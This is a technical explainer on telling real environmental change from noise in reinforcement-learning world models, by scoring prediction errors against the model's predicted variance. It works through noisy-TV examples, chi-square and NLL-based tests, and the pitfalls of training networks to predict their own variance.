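# Telling real change from noise by scoring prediction errors against predicted variance

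## Why a large prediction error does not show that the environment has changed

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program or robot that acts in an environment, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour. Many agents contain a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next observation or state from the current one and the agent's action. The prediction error is the difference between the model's prediction and what the agent then observes. If the environment's rules change after the model has learned them, its predictions get worse, so a rise in prediction error can be a sign of change. Monitoring the error takes little extra computation because the agent already calculates it, and nobody has to tell the agent that the environment has changed.

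Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, gives the example of a robot whose model of its own body becomes outdated as its motors wear and its joints stiffen. Yang trained a simulated walking robot with DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, and then doubled gravity without warning. An alarm based on the model's prediction loss went off 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in each of three runs, and never before it. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler alarm. The world model forecasts several steps ahead, and the system averages the gap between forecast and measurement and treats any average above a fixed threshold as abnormal. A fixed threshold was enough because the error stayed largely flat after training.

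The method relies on that flatness, which depends on the robot's surroundings being nearly predictable. An agent that encounters a source of lasting randomness will keep recording large errors even though its environment has not changed.

### The noisy TV

Researchers first ran into this problem in work on artificial curiosity, where the agent seeks out prediction errors. Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. The reasoning was that the model has something to learn wherever it predicts badly. As it learned, the errors would shrink, the reward would fade and the agent would move on.

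*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a flaw in its author's own idea of rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors. If the environment contains randomness, the agent will stay with the "inherently unpredictable" parts and keep collecting reward there, although the model cannot improve. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the change in the model's reliability instead. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly lawful, the model's error on the lawful reactions fell up to ten times faster under this rule than under random search. To apply the rule, he added a second module that learns how large an error to expect from the world model on a given input. One version estimates the expected squared error separately for each component of the prediction. This is an early method similar to predicted variance, a model's own estimate of how widely outcomes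 will scatter around its prediction.

Any part of an environment that stays unpredictable forever, although its statistics do not change, is now called a noisy TV. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, compares an agent that sits in the dark with one that sits in front of a screen of white noise. The dark soon becomes perfectly predictable, while the screen remains surprising, in the sense of information theory, but gives the agent nothing to learn. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) points out that leaves moving in a breeze have the same effect on an agent that predicts pixels.

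*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents with no reward except prediction error in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents did well in many of them, and the games did not show the problem that random noise can cause. The researchers then put a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning to reach the goal slowed drastically, though some agents still got there reliably if the experiment ran long enough. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, even a perfect model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, meaning its average unpredictability, so the agent goes where entropy is highest.

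*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 pixels. Half the cells are predictable. The other half redraw every pixel at each visit, black or white with equal chance. The best prediction for such a pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error over the whole picture (the square root of the summed squared errors) is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent following the 1990 rule had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells. With Schmidhuber's improvement rule, it was 2.94.

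A change detector that raises an alarm whenever prediction error passes a threshold can mistake noise for change. If the threshold is low, noise sets off repeated false alarms. If it is above the noise, the detector misses any change that produces smaller errors than the noise does. Curiosity research faces a similar problem, because noise attracts agents that seek out prediction errors, but its remedies only partly carry over. Rewarding learning progress, the rate at which errors shrink, avoids noise because errors there never improve. After a real change, however, there is no progress to measure until the model has begun to relearn, which is late for an alarm. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) removes the randomness by having one network predict the output of another, fixed network on the current observation. This detects unfamiliar observations,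 so it would miss a change that produces only familiar ones, such as a switch that used to turn a lamp on and now turns it off.

The noise may also depend on what the agent does. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on with a remote control, and still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem. Statisticians call noise heteroscedastic when its variance depends on the circumstances, here the state and action. A single global threshold for prediction error cannot suit both the times when the screen is on and the times when it is off.

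### What counts as a change

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The environment has changed if this distribution has changed for some states and actions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. There, a transition is out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training.

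Static is not a change under this definition, because the distribution of frames stays the same even though each frame differs from the one before. Walking into a room for the first time is not a change either, since the room is new to the model but its rules may have been the same all along. Prashant and colleagues distinguish "state-based" trouble, where the agent has too little experience of a state or the state is very random, from "environment-based" trouble, where the transition function itself is different. Their final detection condition loses this distinction, because it compares each outcome with the average outcome expected from training and so flags very random states as well. That is sensible for a system that should stop wherever its predictions are unreliable, but an agent that needs to find out whether the rules have changed would mistake a noisy TV for a change.

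*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark of Atari games with several kinds of randomness added, measures the size of a change as the divergence between P(s′ | s, a) at one time and at a later time. This divergence is zero for static, however much it fluctuates. It is above zero for a door that opens less far than it used to, and also for a door that opens as far on average but less regularly, since only the spread has to change. A change can be sudden or gradual, or old rules can return in cycles.

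### Noise, ignorance and change in one number

A large prediction error can come from noise, from the model's lack of data or from a change in the environment. More data of the same kind would remove the uncertainty due to lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) but not the scatter due to noise (aleatoric uncertainty).

Suppose that for some state and action the outcomes have a true mean μ and variance σ², and that the model predicts m. Its expected squared error is

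σ² + (μ − m)².

Now let a change move the true mean by d and leave the variance alone. The expected squared error becomes

σ² + (μ + d − m)².

Here σ² is the noise variance, μ − m is the model's existing bias, and d is the change. The agent can't observe these separately. It sees only a single number that varies randomly around their combined value. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for exploring agents, which want the part of the error that learning could remove but can observe only the total. The bias and the change can even cancel. If a model wrongly predicts 0.8 m for a door that opens 1.0 m, and a new rule then limits the door to 0.8 m, the prediction becomes correct and the model's error falls.

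The size of a prediction error does not show whether more training would remove it. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*, 7.07 is the lowest average error any model can reach on random pixels. A model that has learned nothing about a fixed black-and-white picture and outputs 0.5 for every pixel has the same error, but a little training would remove it.

How the error develops over time helps somewhat more. Error from noise persists, error from ignorance shrinks as data come in, and a change causes a jump in error that shrinks as the model relearns. But a first visit to an unfamiliar room also causes a jump that shrinks. Ordinary learning changes the error too. Yang found that a detector with a fixed baseline would raise false alarms on the learning curve, and instead compared each new loss with a window of recent ones. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues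 list two causes of error besides noise and scarce data: a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. Either can leave a gap μ − m that more data will not close, which is easy to mistake for noise. Comparing several separately trained models helps to identify ignorance, but Hou and colleagues call separating it from noise "extremely challenging".

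### Noise depends on what the agent can observe

A better sensor may reduce random variation that more data cannot. In STORI, for example, two of the types of randomness come from the agent's view of the game rather than from the game itself.

| Type in STORI | What happens | Example | To a change detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: action-dependent | The game sometimes carries out a different action from the one the agent chose | The previous action repeats with some probability | Noise |
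| 2.1: random events | Outcomes vary whatever the agent does | In Breakout, the ball bounces off a block without destroying it, with probability 0.15 | Noise |
| 2.2: concept drift | The rules alter over time | The game gets harder as the agent advances | Change |
| 3.1: representation | The screen holds the information, but the agent must learn to extract it | Ordinary Atari images | Ignorance, until the model learns to read the screen |
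| 3.2: missing state | The screen leaves out something that matters | Invisible blocks in Breakout | Looks like noise |

For an agent that receives an observation o while the full state is s, the variance of what comes next splits into two parts:

Var(s′ | o, a) = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over all the states that the observation could stand for. The left part is genuine randomness. The right part is there only because the agent cannot tell those states apart.

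Suppose a door opens 1.0 m on average when an inner latch is free and 0.8 m when it is caught, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m in both cases. The latch catches at random half the time. An agent that can see the latch faces a variance of 0.01 m². If the agent can't see the latch, the difference between the two averages adds another 0.01 m², which raises the variance to 0.02 m² and the standard deviation to about 0.14 m. Watching the door open more times would not reduce this variance, but seeing the latch would halve it.

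Whether the environment has changed also depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose the hidden latch stays free for years and then catches for good. The distribution of what follows a push is now different for the agent, so this is a change by the definition above. Somebody who can see the latch would find the rules unchanged, because a caught latch always meant 0.8 m. Whether a hidden variable shows up as noise or as change depends largely on how often it moves. A latch that flips every few pushes is noise, and one that flips once is a change. Between those extremes, the answer depends on how long a stretch of experience the detector compares.

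Whether error is irreducible also depends on the model. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical learner although a very short program can produce all of them. Similarly, a television driven by a formula would be perfectly predictable to a model that contained the formula but would look like static to a model without it.

### A television and a door

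Suppose an agent is in a room with a television and a door. At every step it reads the brightness of the screen and pushes the door. The brightness varies independently from step to step, following a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The distance the door opens is also normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The agent's world model has been trained on both for long enough that its uncertainty about the two distributions is negligible, and it predicts 50 and 1.0 m. Then somebody screws a stop into the floor, and the door opens only 0.8 m on average, with the same standard deviation as before.

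Let the agent add up the squared errors for the two quantities and watch the total.

| | Television | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error before the stop | 100 | 0.01 | 100.01 |
| Expected squared error after the stop | 100 | 0.05 | 100.05 |
| Standard deviation of the squared error, before the stop | 141 | 0.014 | 141 |

The door's 0.05 is its old variance of 0.01 plus the square of the 0.2 m shift. The 141 is the standard deviation of the squared error, which for normally distributed errors is √2 times the variance. The shift therefore raises the total by 0.04 on average, while noise moves it by about 141 from one step to the next. Averaging over n steps divides these swings by √n, so the agent would have to push the door about 50 million times to reduce them to half of the 0.04 rise, which makes the raw error useless in practice for detecting the shift.

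The door's own readings would be enough to show that it has changed. Their new average is two of the old standard deviations below the prediction, a difference that the mean of ten pushes would reliably detect.

Part of the trouble is that a sum of raw squared errors weights each quantity by how much it fluctuates in the units chosen for it. If the designer had recorded the door in millimetres, its variance would be 10,000, the expected total would go from 10,100 to 50,100, and the change would be obvious within a few pushes, even though the room is the same. Watching the door alone would work here, but only if the designer knew beforehand which quantity was going to change, and a camera image has thousands of pixels. Dividing each error by the scatter the model predicts for that quantity removes the units and puts the television and the door on the same scale.

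## Dividing the error by the predicted variance

To put an error on a common scale, the agent needs a model that predicts how widely a reading will scatter as well as where it will fall. For each reading, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s. The simplest assumption is that the reading follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with those two parameters. When the reading x arrives, the agent computes the normalised error

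z = (x − m) / s.

In the room with the television and the door, a brightness of 63 gives z = (63 − 50) / 10 = 1.3, and an opening of 0.8 m gives z = (0.8 − 1.0) / 0.1 = −2. The television's raw error is 65 times as large as the door's, but the door's error is more unusual.

If m and s are correct, z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whatever the units, so z² averages 1. If the readings really have mean μ and variance σ², the average is

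E[z²] = (σ² + (μ − m)²) / s².

The numerator is the expected squared error. For the television, both the numerator and s² are 100, so the score averages 1 before and after somebody screws the stop into the floor. For the door, the numerator rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while s² stays at 0.01, so the average score rises from 1 to 5. Since the model can predict a different s for each state and action, the score also works for a television that the agent switches on by remote control. The model predicts a large s when the screen is on and a small s when it is off, and the score averages 1 in both cases.

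### Adding up many readings

An agent with d readings can add up their squares:

S = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d².

If the model is right, each term averages 1, so S averages d. If the noise is also normal and independent from reading to reading, S follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. Its variance is 2d. In the room d is 2, so before the change S averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. After the change it averages 6. With raw squared errors, the agent needed about 50 million pushes to bring the noise down to half the rise. With S the rise is 4 and the noise is 2, so one push is enough.

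Engineers in radar tracking and navigation have long used this score to check Kalman filters, algorithms that estimate a moving object's state from noisy measurements. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) gives the general form, eᵀC⁻¹e, where e is the vector of errors and C is the covariance matrix that the filter predicts for them. C is the sum of the filter's uncertainty about the object's state and the sensor noise. When C contains no correlations between errors, the formula reduces to S.

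Learned world models often predict only the variances. If the noise in different readings is correlated, S still averages d but has a wider spread than the chi-square distribution. Suppose a flickering lamp brightens and darkens all 10,000 pixels of an image together. The standard deviation of S is then about 14,000 instead of 141, and a threshold that should give false alarms on 5% of frames gives them on nearly a third.

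S divided by d, averaged over many steps, should be close to 1. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), an average above 1 means that either the predicted variance is too small or the predictions are biased, and an average below 1 means that the predicted variance is too large.

Or describes a problem with this check. Tracking systems usually discard any measurement whose score exceeds a limit, treating it as an outlier, and compute their statistics from the rest. The average score of the rest is below d even when the filter is correct. When d is 2, a limit that keeps 95% of measurements lowers the average from 2 to about 1.7. An algorithm that takes the low average as a sign that its variance estimate is too large will reduce the estimate and then reject even more valid measurements. A change detector has another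 reason to score every measurement before discarding any, because a change produces the high scores that such a limit removes.

### Why the raw negative log-likelihood is not enough

Many world models train by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The agent therefore has this number already and could monitor it directly. For one normal reading it is

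NLL = ½z² + ln s + ½ ln(2π).

For a continuous quantity the probability is a density, which can exceed 1, so the NLL can be negative. The NLL includes ln s as well as z², and ln s is large for a noisy reading however good the prediction is. On an ordinary step, the television's NLL is 0.5 + 2.30 + 0.92, or about 3.7 nats. The changed door's NLL is 2.5 − 2.30 + 0.92, or about 1.1 nats. By this measure the television looks more than three times as suspicious as the door, although only the door has changed.

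The comparison also depends on units. Recording the door in millimetres instead of metres adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to its NLL, which gives even the unchanged door a worse score than the television.

Subtracting the NLL that the model itself expects solves both problems. This expected value is the entropy of the predicted distribution, H = ½ + ln s + ½ ln(2π), and the difference is

NLL − H = ½(z² − 1).

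For d independent readings, the corrected NLL is ½(S − d), where S is the sum of squared normalised errors, so the two carry the same information.

| Average, in nats | Television, before and after | Door before the stop | Door after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 3.72 | −0.88 | 1.12 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 3.72 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Image models have the same problem. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model that learned from small photographs of animals and vehicles and then gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) suggests a cause. The average NLL on any data equals the divergence between the data and the model plus the entropy of the data. Pictures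 of house numbers are simpler and so presumably have lower entropy, which can outweigh their larger divergence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments on this and accept that poor model fit may also contribute. They point out that the entropy cancels when the agent compares two models' scores on the same data, though this requires a second model.

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the correction into a test, which averages the NLL over a batch of images, subtracts the model's entropy and flags the batch if the result is too far from zero in either direction. For normal readings with equal variances, the test statistic for a single image is ½|S − d|. They estimated the entropy from the average NLL on the training images, which worked much better than drawing samples from the model, and set the threshold using held-out images. With the model trained on animals and vehicles, the test flagged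 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of batches of ordinary photographs. It failed with a model trained on pictures of clothing. Pictures of letters had almost the same NLLs as the clothing, so the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25.

### Subtracting the variance instead of dividing by it

An agent can also subtract its predicted variance from the squared error, scoring e² − s² instead of e²/s², where e = x − m. Under pure noise, both scores have a constant average, 0 for subtraction and 1 for division, but they behave differently in the room.

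| Score | Television, before and after | Door before the stop | Door after the stop | Standard deviation of the total before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error e² | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 141 |
| After subtraction, e² − s² | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 141 |
| After division, e²/s² | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

After subtraction, the television's score averages zero but still swings by 141 from step to step, so the agent would still need 50 million pushes to notice the door in the total. Dividing the error by the predicted variance also shrinks the swings.

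Errors in the variance estimate affect the two scores differently. If the model predicts a variance of 90 for the television instead of 100, subtraction leaves a constant surplus of 10, which is 250 times the rise caused by the door, while division gives an average of 1.11 instead of 1. Division is less reliable when the model is overconfident about a nearly predictable reading. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.01 m for a door that really varies by 0.1 m, the divided score averages 100 even though nothing has changed, while subtraction leaves a surplus of only about 0.01. Practical detectors therefore need a minimum value for s.

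Subtraction suits an exploring agent better than it suits a change detector. The agent learns from rewards over many steps, so it may be enough that noise adds no reward on average. Subtraction also keeps the original units, so the agent gets more reward for a large error that the model could learn to avoid than for a small one. Some exploration methods divide instead. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) rewards an agent with the logarithm of 1 plus the ratio of the model's epistemic variance to the noise variance. If the noise is the same everywhere, this reward is closely related to the epistemic variance alone. The ratio matters more when the noise varies from place to place, because the same epistemic variance then gives a smaller reward where there is more noise.

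### Aleatoric mapping agents

The early test of subtraction comes from research on curiosity. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, built agents whose network has two outputs, one for the mean of the next observation and one for its variance. They called them aleatoric mapping agents. The reward for each step is

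r = ‖x − m‖² − η(s₁² + … + s_d²),

where η sets how strongly the predicted variance counts against the error. The network trains on a modified NLL, which for each reading is e²/s² + λ ln s². The second term penalises large predicted variances, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a given average squared error, this loss is smallest when s² equals that average divided by λ. A λ of 1 therefore aims at the true scatter, while a λ of 0.1 aims at a variance ten times too large.

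They first tried the method without an agent, on pairs of handwritten digits. If the first image was a 0, the second was the same image. If the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. A network that learned only to minimise squared error kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs. The network with a variance output learned to predict high variance for them, and the two kinds of pair ended up with equal rewards.

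The experiments in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors, added an action that replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. Agents that followed raw prediction error explored far fewer states when this "noisy TV" was present, while aleatoric mapping agents were almost unaffected. Random network distillation did badly with the TV, but ensemble disagreement still worked well. In Mario and Space Invaders, the added action showed random photographs. Aleatoric mapping agents did far better there than agents rewarded for raw pixel error, and the ensembles were also drawn to the TV. Without a TV, random network distillation and another method that ignores whatever the agent cannot influence did better than aleatoric mapping agents.

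The Atari game Bank Heist has a noisy TV problem because the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. An earlier kind of curious agent kept driving in and out, and adding the variance output to it stopped this behavior.

The results in Minigrid depended heavily on λ, as these counts of novel states show:

| λ | η | With the TV | Without the TV |
|---|---|---|---|
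| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 107 | 115 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 44 |

The counts are rough because they come from an early version of the code and cover one of 16 parallel copies of the agent, but a drop from 92 to 5 is too large to dismiss. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute it to Minigrid's sparse observations, which made the network tend to predict low variance. They also clipped rewards to between 0 and 1, which may have contributed. Clipping removes negative fluctuations and keeps positive ones, so noise that would earn zero reward on average earns a positive reward instead. A λ of 0.1 compensates by making the network predict too much variance. Mario, where they did not clip rewards, was less sensitive to λ. With η at 2, the agent's greatest distance with the TV was 715 at a λ of 1 and 451 at a λ of 10.

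A setting that helps an exploring agent ignore noise could make a change detector miss real changes. If a λ of 0.1 produced variances ten times too large, the door's normalised score would average 0.1 before the stop and 0.5 after it. A detector that checks whether the average rises above 1 would miss the change, but one that compares the score with its earlier level could still detect the fivefold rise.

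Hou and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, later found that aleatoric mapping agents were slow to learn what to ignore. On the handwritten digits, the rewards took about 400 training steps to settle at zero, compared with about 150 for the rival method. Until the rewards settled, the random pairs earned a different reward from the predictable ones. In a simulated task with a car in a valley, the agents covered 33.0% of the possible states, but only 13.2% when one of their actions could trigger random observations.

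All of these experiments tested exploration in environments whose rules never changed, and the researchers measured how much the agents explored or how their rewards developed. The results are good evidence that a predicted variance can stop noise from attracting an agent, but they do not show that a real change would stand out.

### Division tested on a crane

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested division on a task much closer to change detection. They monitored a real robotic crane with a world model trained in simulation. They divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation to get z, then averaged the absolute value of z over a window of 20 steps. The data consisted of 80 normal runs, 40 in which something struck the load or its cable, and 120 in which one of the three motors ran at 75%, 50%, 25%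 or 0% of its normal speed. Under a normal distribution the absolute value of z should average about 0.80, but they instead compared each score with scores from ten normal runs, so an imperfect variance estimate did less harm.

The normalised error detected collisions well and became more useful as motor faults grew more severe. Mild motor faults showed up better in a second signal, the system's estimate of hidden properties such as motor strength. With both signals and accurate motion-capture measurements, the best version reached an average precision of 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random signal scores 0.17. With noisier camera measurements alone, it reached 0.77. Three detectors that used only prediction error lost 44% of their average precision when cameras replaced motion capture. Beddow and colleagues describe the error signal as inherently sensitive to noise.

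### Shifts that are small compared with the noise

If a change moves the mean by k standard deviations, z² averages 1 + k². The door moves by two standard deviations, so its score averages 5. If the television's average brightness drops from 50 to 49, k is 0.1 and the average score rises from 1 to 1.01, while noise moves the score by about 1.4 at every step. The agent would have to average about 80,000 steps to reduce the noise to half the size of that rise. Noisier sensors have the same effect as a smaller change, because they increase the standard deviation and so reduce k.

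Part of the difficulty is that squaring z discards its sign. After the drop in brightness, z averages −0.1, and averaging z without squaring it would reach the same standard in about 400 steps. Squaring does no harm when shifts are as large as the door's, but an agent that expects small, steady shifts should track the average of z as well as the average of z².

### A television that freezes

Suppose the television freezes at a brightness of 50. The distribution of the next frame has changed, but z is now always 0, so a test that raises an alarm only when the score is too high will never detect the change.

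A two-sided test can detect scores that are too low as well as too high. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes the standard version for Kalman filters, which accepts a model only if the summed score lies between a lower and an upper limit from the chi-square distribution. For one reading per step over ten steps, the 95% limits are about 3.2 and 20.5. The frozen screen scores 0, below the lower limit, and the changed door averages 50, far above the upper one. *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021) instead takes the ratio of the average score to its expected value and uses the absolute value of its logarithm. The score cannot go below zero but has no upper bound, and the logarithm corrects for this by counting a score five times too high the same as one five times too low.

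Even a two-sided test can miss real changes. If the television freezes at 60 instead, one standard deviation above the mean, z² is 1 at every step and the score looks normal. The average of z² also stays at 1 if the average brightness rises by 8 while the standard deviation falls from 10 to 6, because the expected squared error is still 36 + 64 = 100. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warn more generally that the divergence and the entropy of new data can both differ from the old values and still add up to a similar likelihood. The average of z would reveal both changes, since it goes from 0 to 1 for the frozen screen and to 0.8 for the brighter one.

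### One changed reading among thousands

Adding up the scores works well with two readings but poorly with the thousands in a camera image. Suppose the door's position is one of 10,000 independent readings. S then has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 141, and the stop still raises the mean by only 4. The agent needs about 5,000 pushes to meet the standard it met in one push with two readings. Dividing by the predicted variance puts all the readings on the same scale, but the 9,999 that have not changed still add noise to the sum.

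Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, studied this effect for detectors that monitor the log-likelihood. For normal data with d dimensions, the log-likelihood has a variance of d/2. They measured detectability as the squared shift in the average log-likelihood relative to the variance of the log-likelihood, and proved that for a change of fixed size it is at most a constant divided by d. In simulations with 1 to 128 dimensions, they compared 500 observations from before a change with 500 from after. The power of two standard statistical tests fell substantially as d grew, even when the detector knew the true distribution. They found that the loss can be harmful with as few as ten dimensions. Power need not fall if every added reading carries new information about the change, because the size of the change then grows with d.

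An agent can avoid the dilution by testing each reading separately. With 10,000 readings, it needs a strict threshold of about 4.6 standard deviations for a 5% chance of any false alarm. The average of the door's z over ten pushes would exceed that about 96% of the time. Separate tests work for a change in one place but not for a slight change everywhere. If each of the 10,000 readings shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, hardly any single reading comes near the threshold, but S rises by 400 in a single frame, which is easy to detect.

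*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports that most changes to its test environments raised the average prediction error, but some were indistinguishable from noise. Local changes tended to produce large errors in a few variables, while global changes often produced small errors in many. An agent that doesn't know which kind to expect can compute the score for single readings, groups of neighbouring pixels and the whole image, but each level then needs a stricter threshold. Scores for single readings also can't reveal a change in how readings vary together, as Alippi and colleagues point out, so an agent that needs to notice such changes has to predict correlations as well as variances.

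## Training a model to predict its own variance, and checking it

The normalised error is only as reliable as the predicted standard deviation used to calculate it. An agent usually sees only one outcome for a given state and action, which doesn't show how much outcomes vary, so the model has to learn the variation from its errors across many similar situations.

The standard method dates from 1994, when David Nix and Andreas Weigend built a neural network with one output for the mean and another for the variance. Their network had two parts that shared only the input layer, while most recent versions add a variance output to a single network. An exponential or similar function keeps the variance positive. The network trains by minimising the Gaussian NLL from the previous section, which without its constant is

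L = ½ ln s² + (x − m)² / (2s²).

A larger s² makes the fraction smaller but the logarithm larger, so the network can't lower its loss simply by predicting enormous scatter everywhere. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the two gradients by holding one output fixed while varying the other:

∂L/∂m = (m − x) / s²

∂L/∂s² = (s² − (x − m)²) / (2s⁴)

Training pulls m towards the observed value, and pulls harder where s² is small. It raises s² when the squared error is larger than s² and lowers it when the squared error is smaller. Over many outcomes, the pushes on s² balance when s² equals the average squared error. That average is the noise variance plus the square of the model's bias, so the best variance for a given m is

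s² = σ² + (μ − m)².

The model that wrongly predicts 0.8 m for a door that opens 1.0 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, learns a variance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Its z² then averages exactly 1, as it would for a perfect model. If a stop reduces the average opening to 0.6 m without changing the spread, the model is wrong by 0.2 m in the other direction, so the average squared error is still 0.05 and z² still averages 1. The door's average opening has moved by four of its true standard deviations, but the change shows only in the sign of z, whose average goes from about +0.9 to −0.9. If the model keeps training after a real change, the same gradient widens the variance to cover the new errors. Training can also go wrong in several ways even if nothing changes.

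### Badly fitted regions come to look noisy

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict both a sine curve and the variance of its own errors. The curve had an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. After ten million updates, the network still fitted much of the curve badly, whereas one that minimised squared error fitted it in a hundred thousand. The failure persisted across optimisers, settings and architectures.

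The network first learns roughly the best straight line through the data. Errors above and below the line balance, so the gradient that would bend it is small, and the predicted variance adapts to the remaining errors. A flat line through this curve has an average squared error of about 0.08. Where the network does begin to follow the curve, the predicted variance shrinks towards the true value of 0.0001. Because the gradient for the mean is divided by s², an error of a given size then counts about 800 times as much in a well-fitted stretch as in a badly fitted one. Training therefore keeps improving the well-fitted stretches and does little for the rest. Seitzer and colleagues estimated that a point in the badly fitted region ended up counting as if training drew it with a probability of 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under even sampling.

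A detector would barely respond to a change in the neglected region. If the whole curve moved up by 0.1, which is ten true standard deviations, the average z² there would rise from 1 to about 1.12, compared with 101 for a correct model.

The neglected cases can also be the most important ones. Seitzer and colleagues trained models to predict how an object moves when an agent acts on it, and plain NLL training gave high variances to the fraction of the data that captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

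Researchers disagree about how common this problem is. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, did not see it when they predicted properties of molecules, people's ages from photographs, and values in tables of data. Plain NLL training gave means about as accurate as squared error did, if they trained until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped when the NLL on validation data was lowest, before the mean had converged. Stopping too early can't explain the failure on the sine curve, however, because Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, repeated that experiment with 1,000 points, got the same failure and found that longer training did not help. Whether a network gets stuck seems to depend on the data, so a designer has to test for it.

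### Signal or noise: the effect of regularisation

A flexible network can fit the same data by treating every fluctuation as signal and predicting almost no noise, or by predicting a flat mean and treating every fluctuation as noise. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that the outcome depends on regularisation, a penalty on large network weights that favours smooth functions. Even a tiny penalty on the mean network could produce a constant mean, with the variance output accounting for all the remaining errors.

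Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, mapped these outcomes using the loss

ρ × NLL + (1 − ρ) × [γ × (mean penalty) + (1 − γ) × (variance penalty)].

ρ sets the weight on fitting the data relative to smoothness, and γ divides the smoothing between the two networks. The resulting map resembles a phase diagram in physics, with five regions and some sharp boundaries between them.

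| Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Likely effect on a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong overall | Nearly constant | Nearly constant | Scores carry little information |
| Strong on the mean | Flat | Follows the size of the errors | Misses changes, because signal counts as noise |
| Weak on the mean | Passes through the training points | Near zero | False alarms on new data |
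| Strong enough on the mean, very weak on the variance | Does not overfit | Spiky, matching each training error | False alarms in some places, missed changes in others |
| Balanced | Follows the main structure | Follows the real noise | Works as intended |

The balanced region is fairly narrow. Wong-Toi and colleagues also proved, for an idealised model that replaces the networks with smooth functions, that the loss has no lower limit if only one of the two functions is penalised. A flexible enough mean can pass exactly through the training data, and shrinking the variance then keeps lowering the loss. On fresh outcomes, noise keeps the average squared error above zero, so shrinking the variance eventually raises the loss.

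With identical penalties but different random starting weights, some of their neural networks overfitted and others underfitted. A designer who retrains a world model with settings that worked before should therefore check the new copy too.

### Memorised data and collapsing variance

Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, noise included. Once the error at a training point reaches zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted variance s² becomes 1/(2s²). This is always positive and grows as s² shrinks, so training keeps lowering s². On new data, the predicted variance then reflects only how closely the model memorized its training data.

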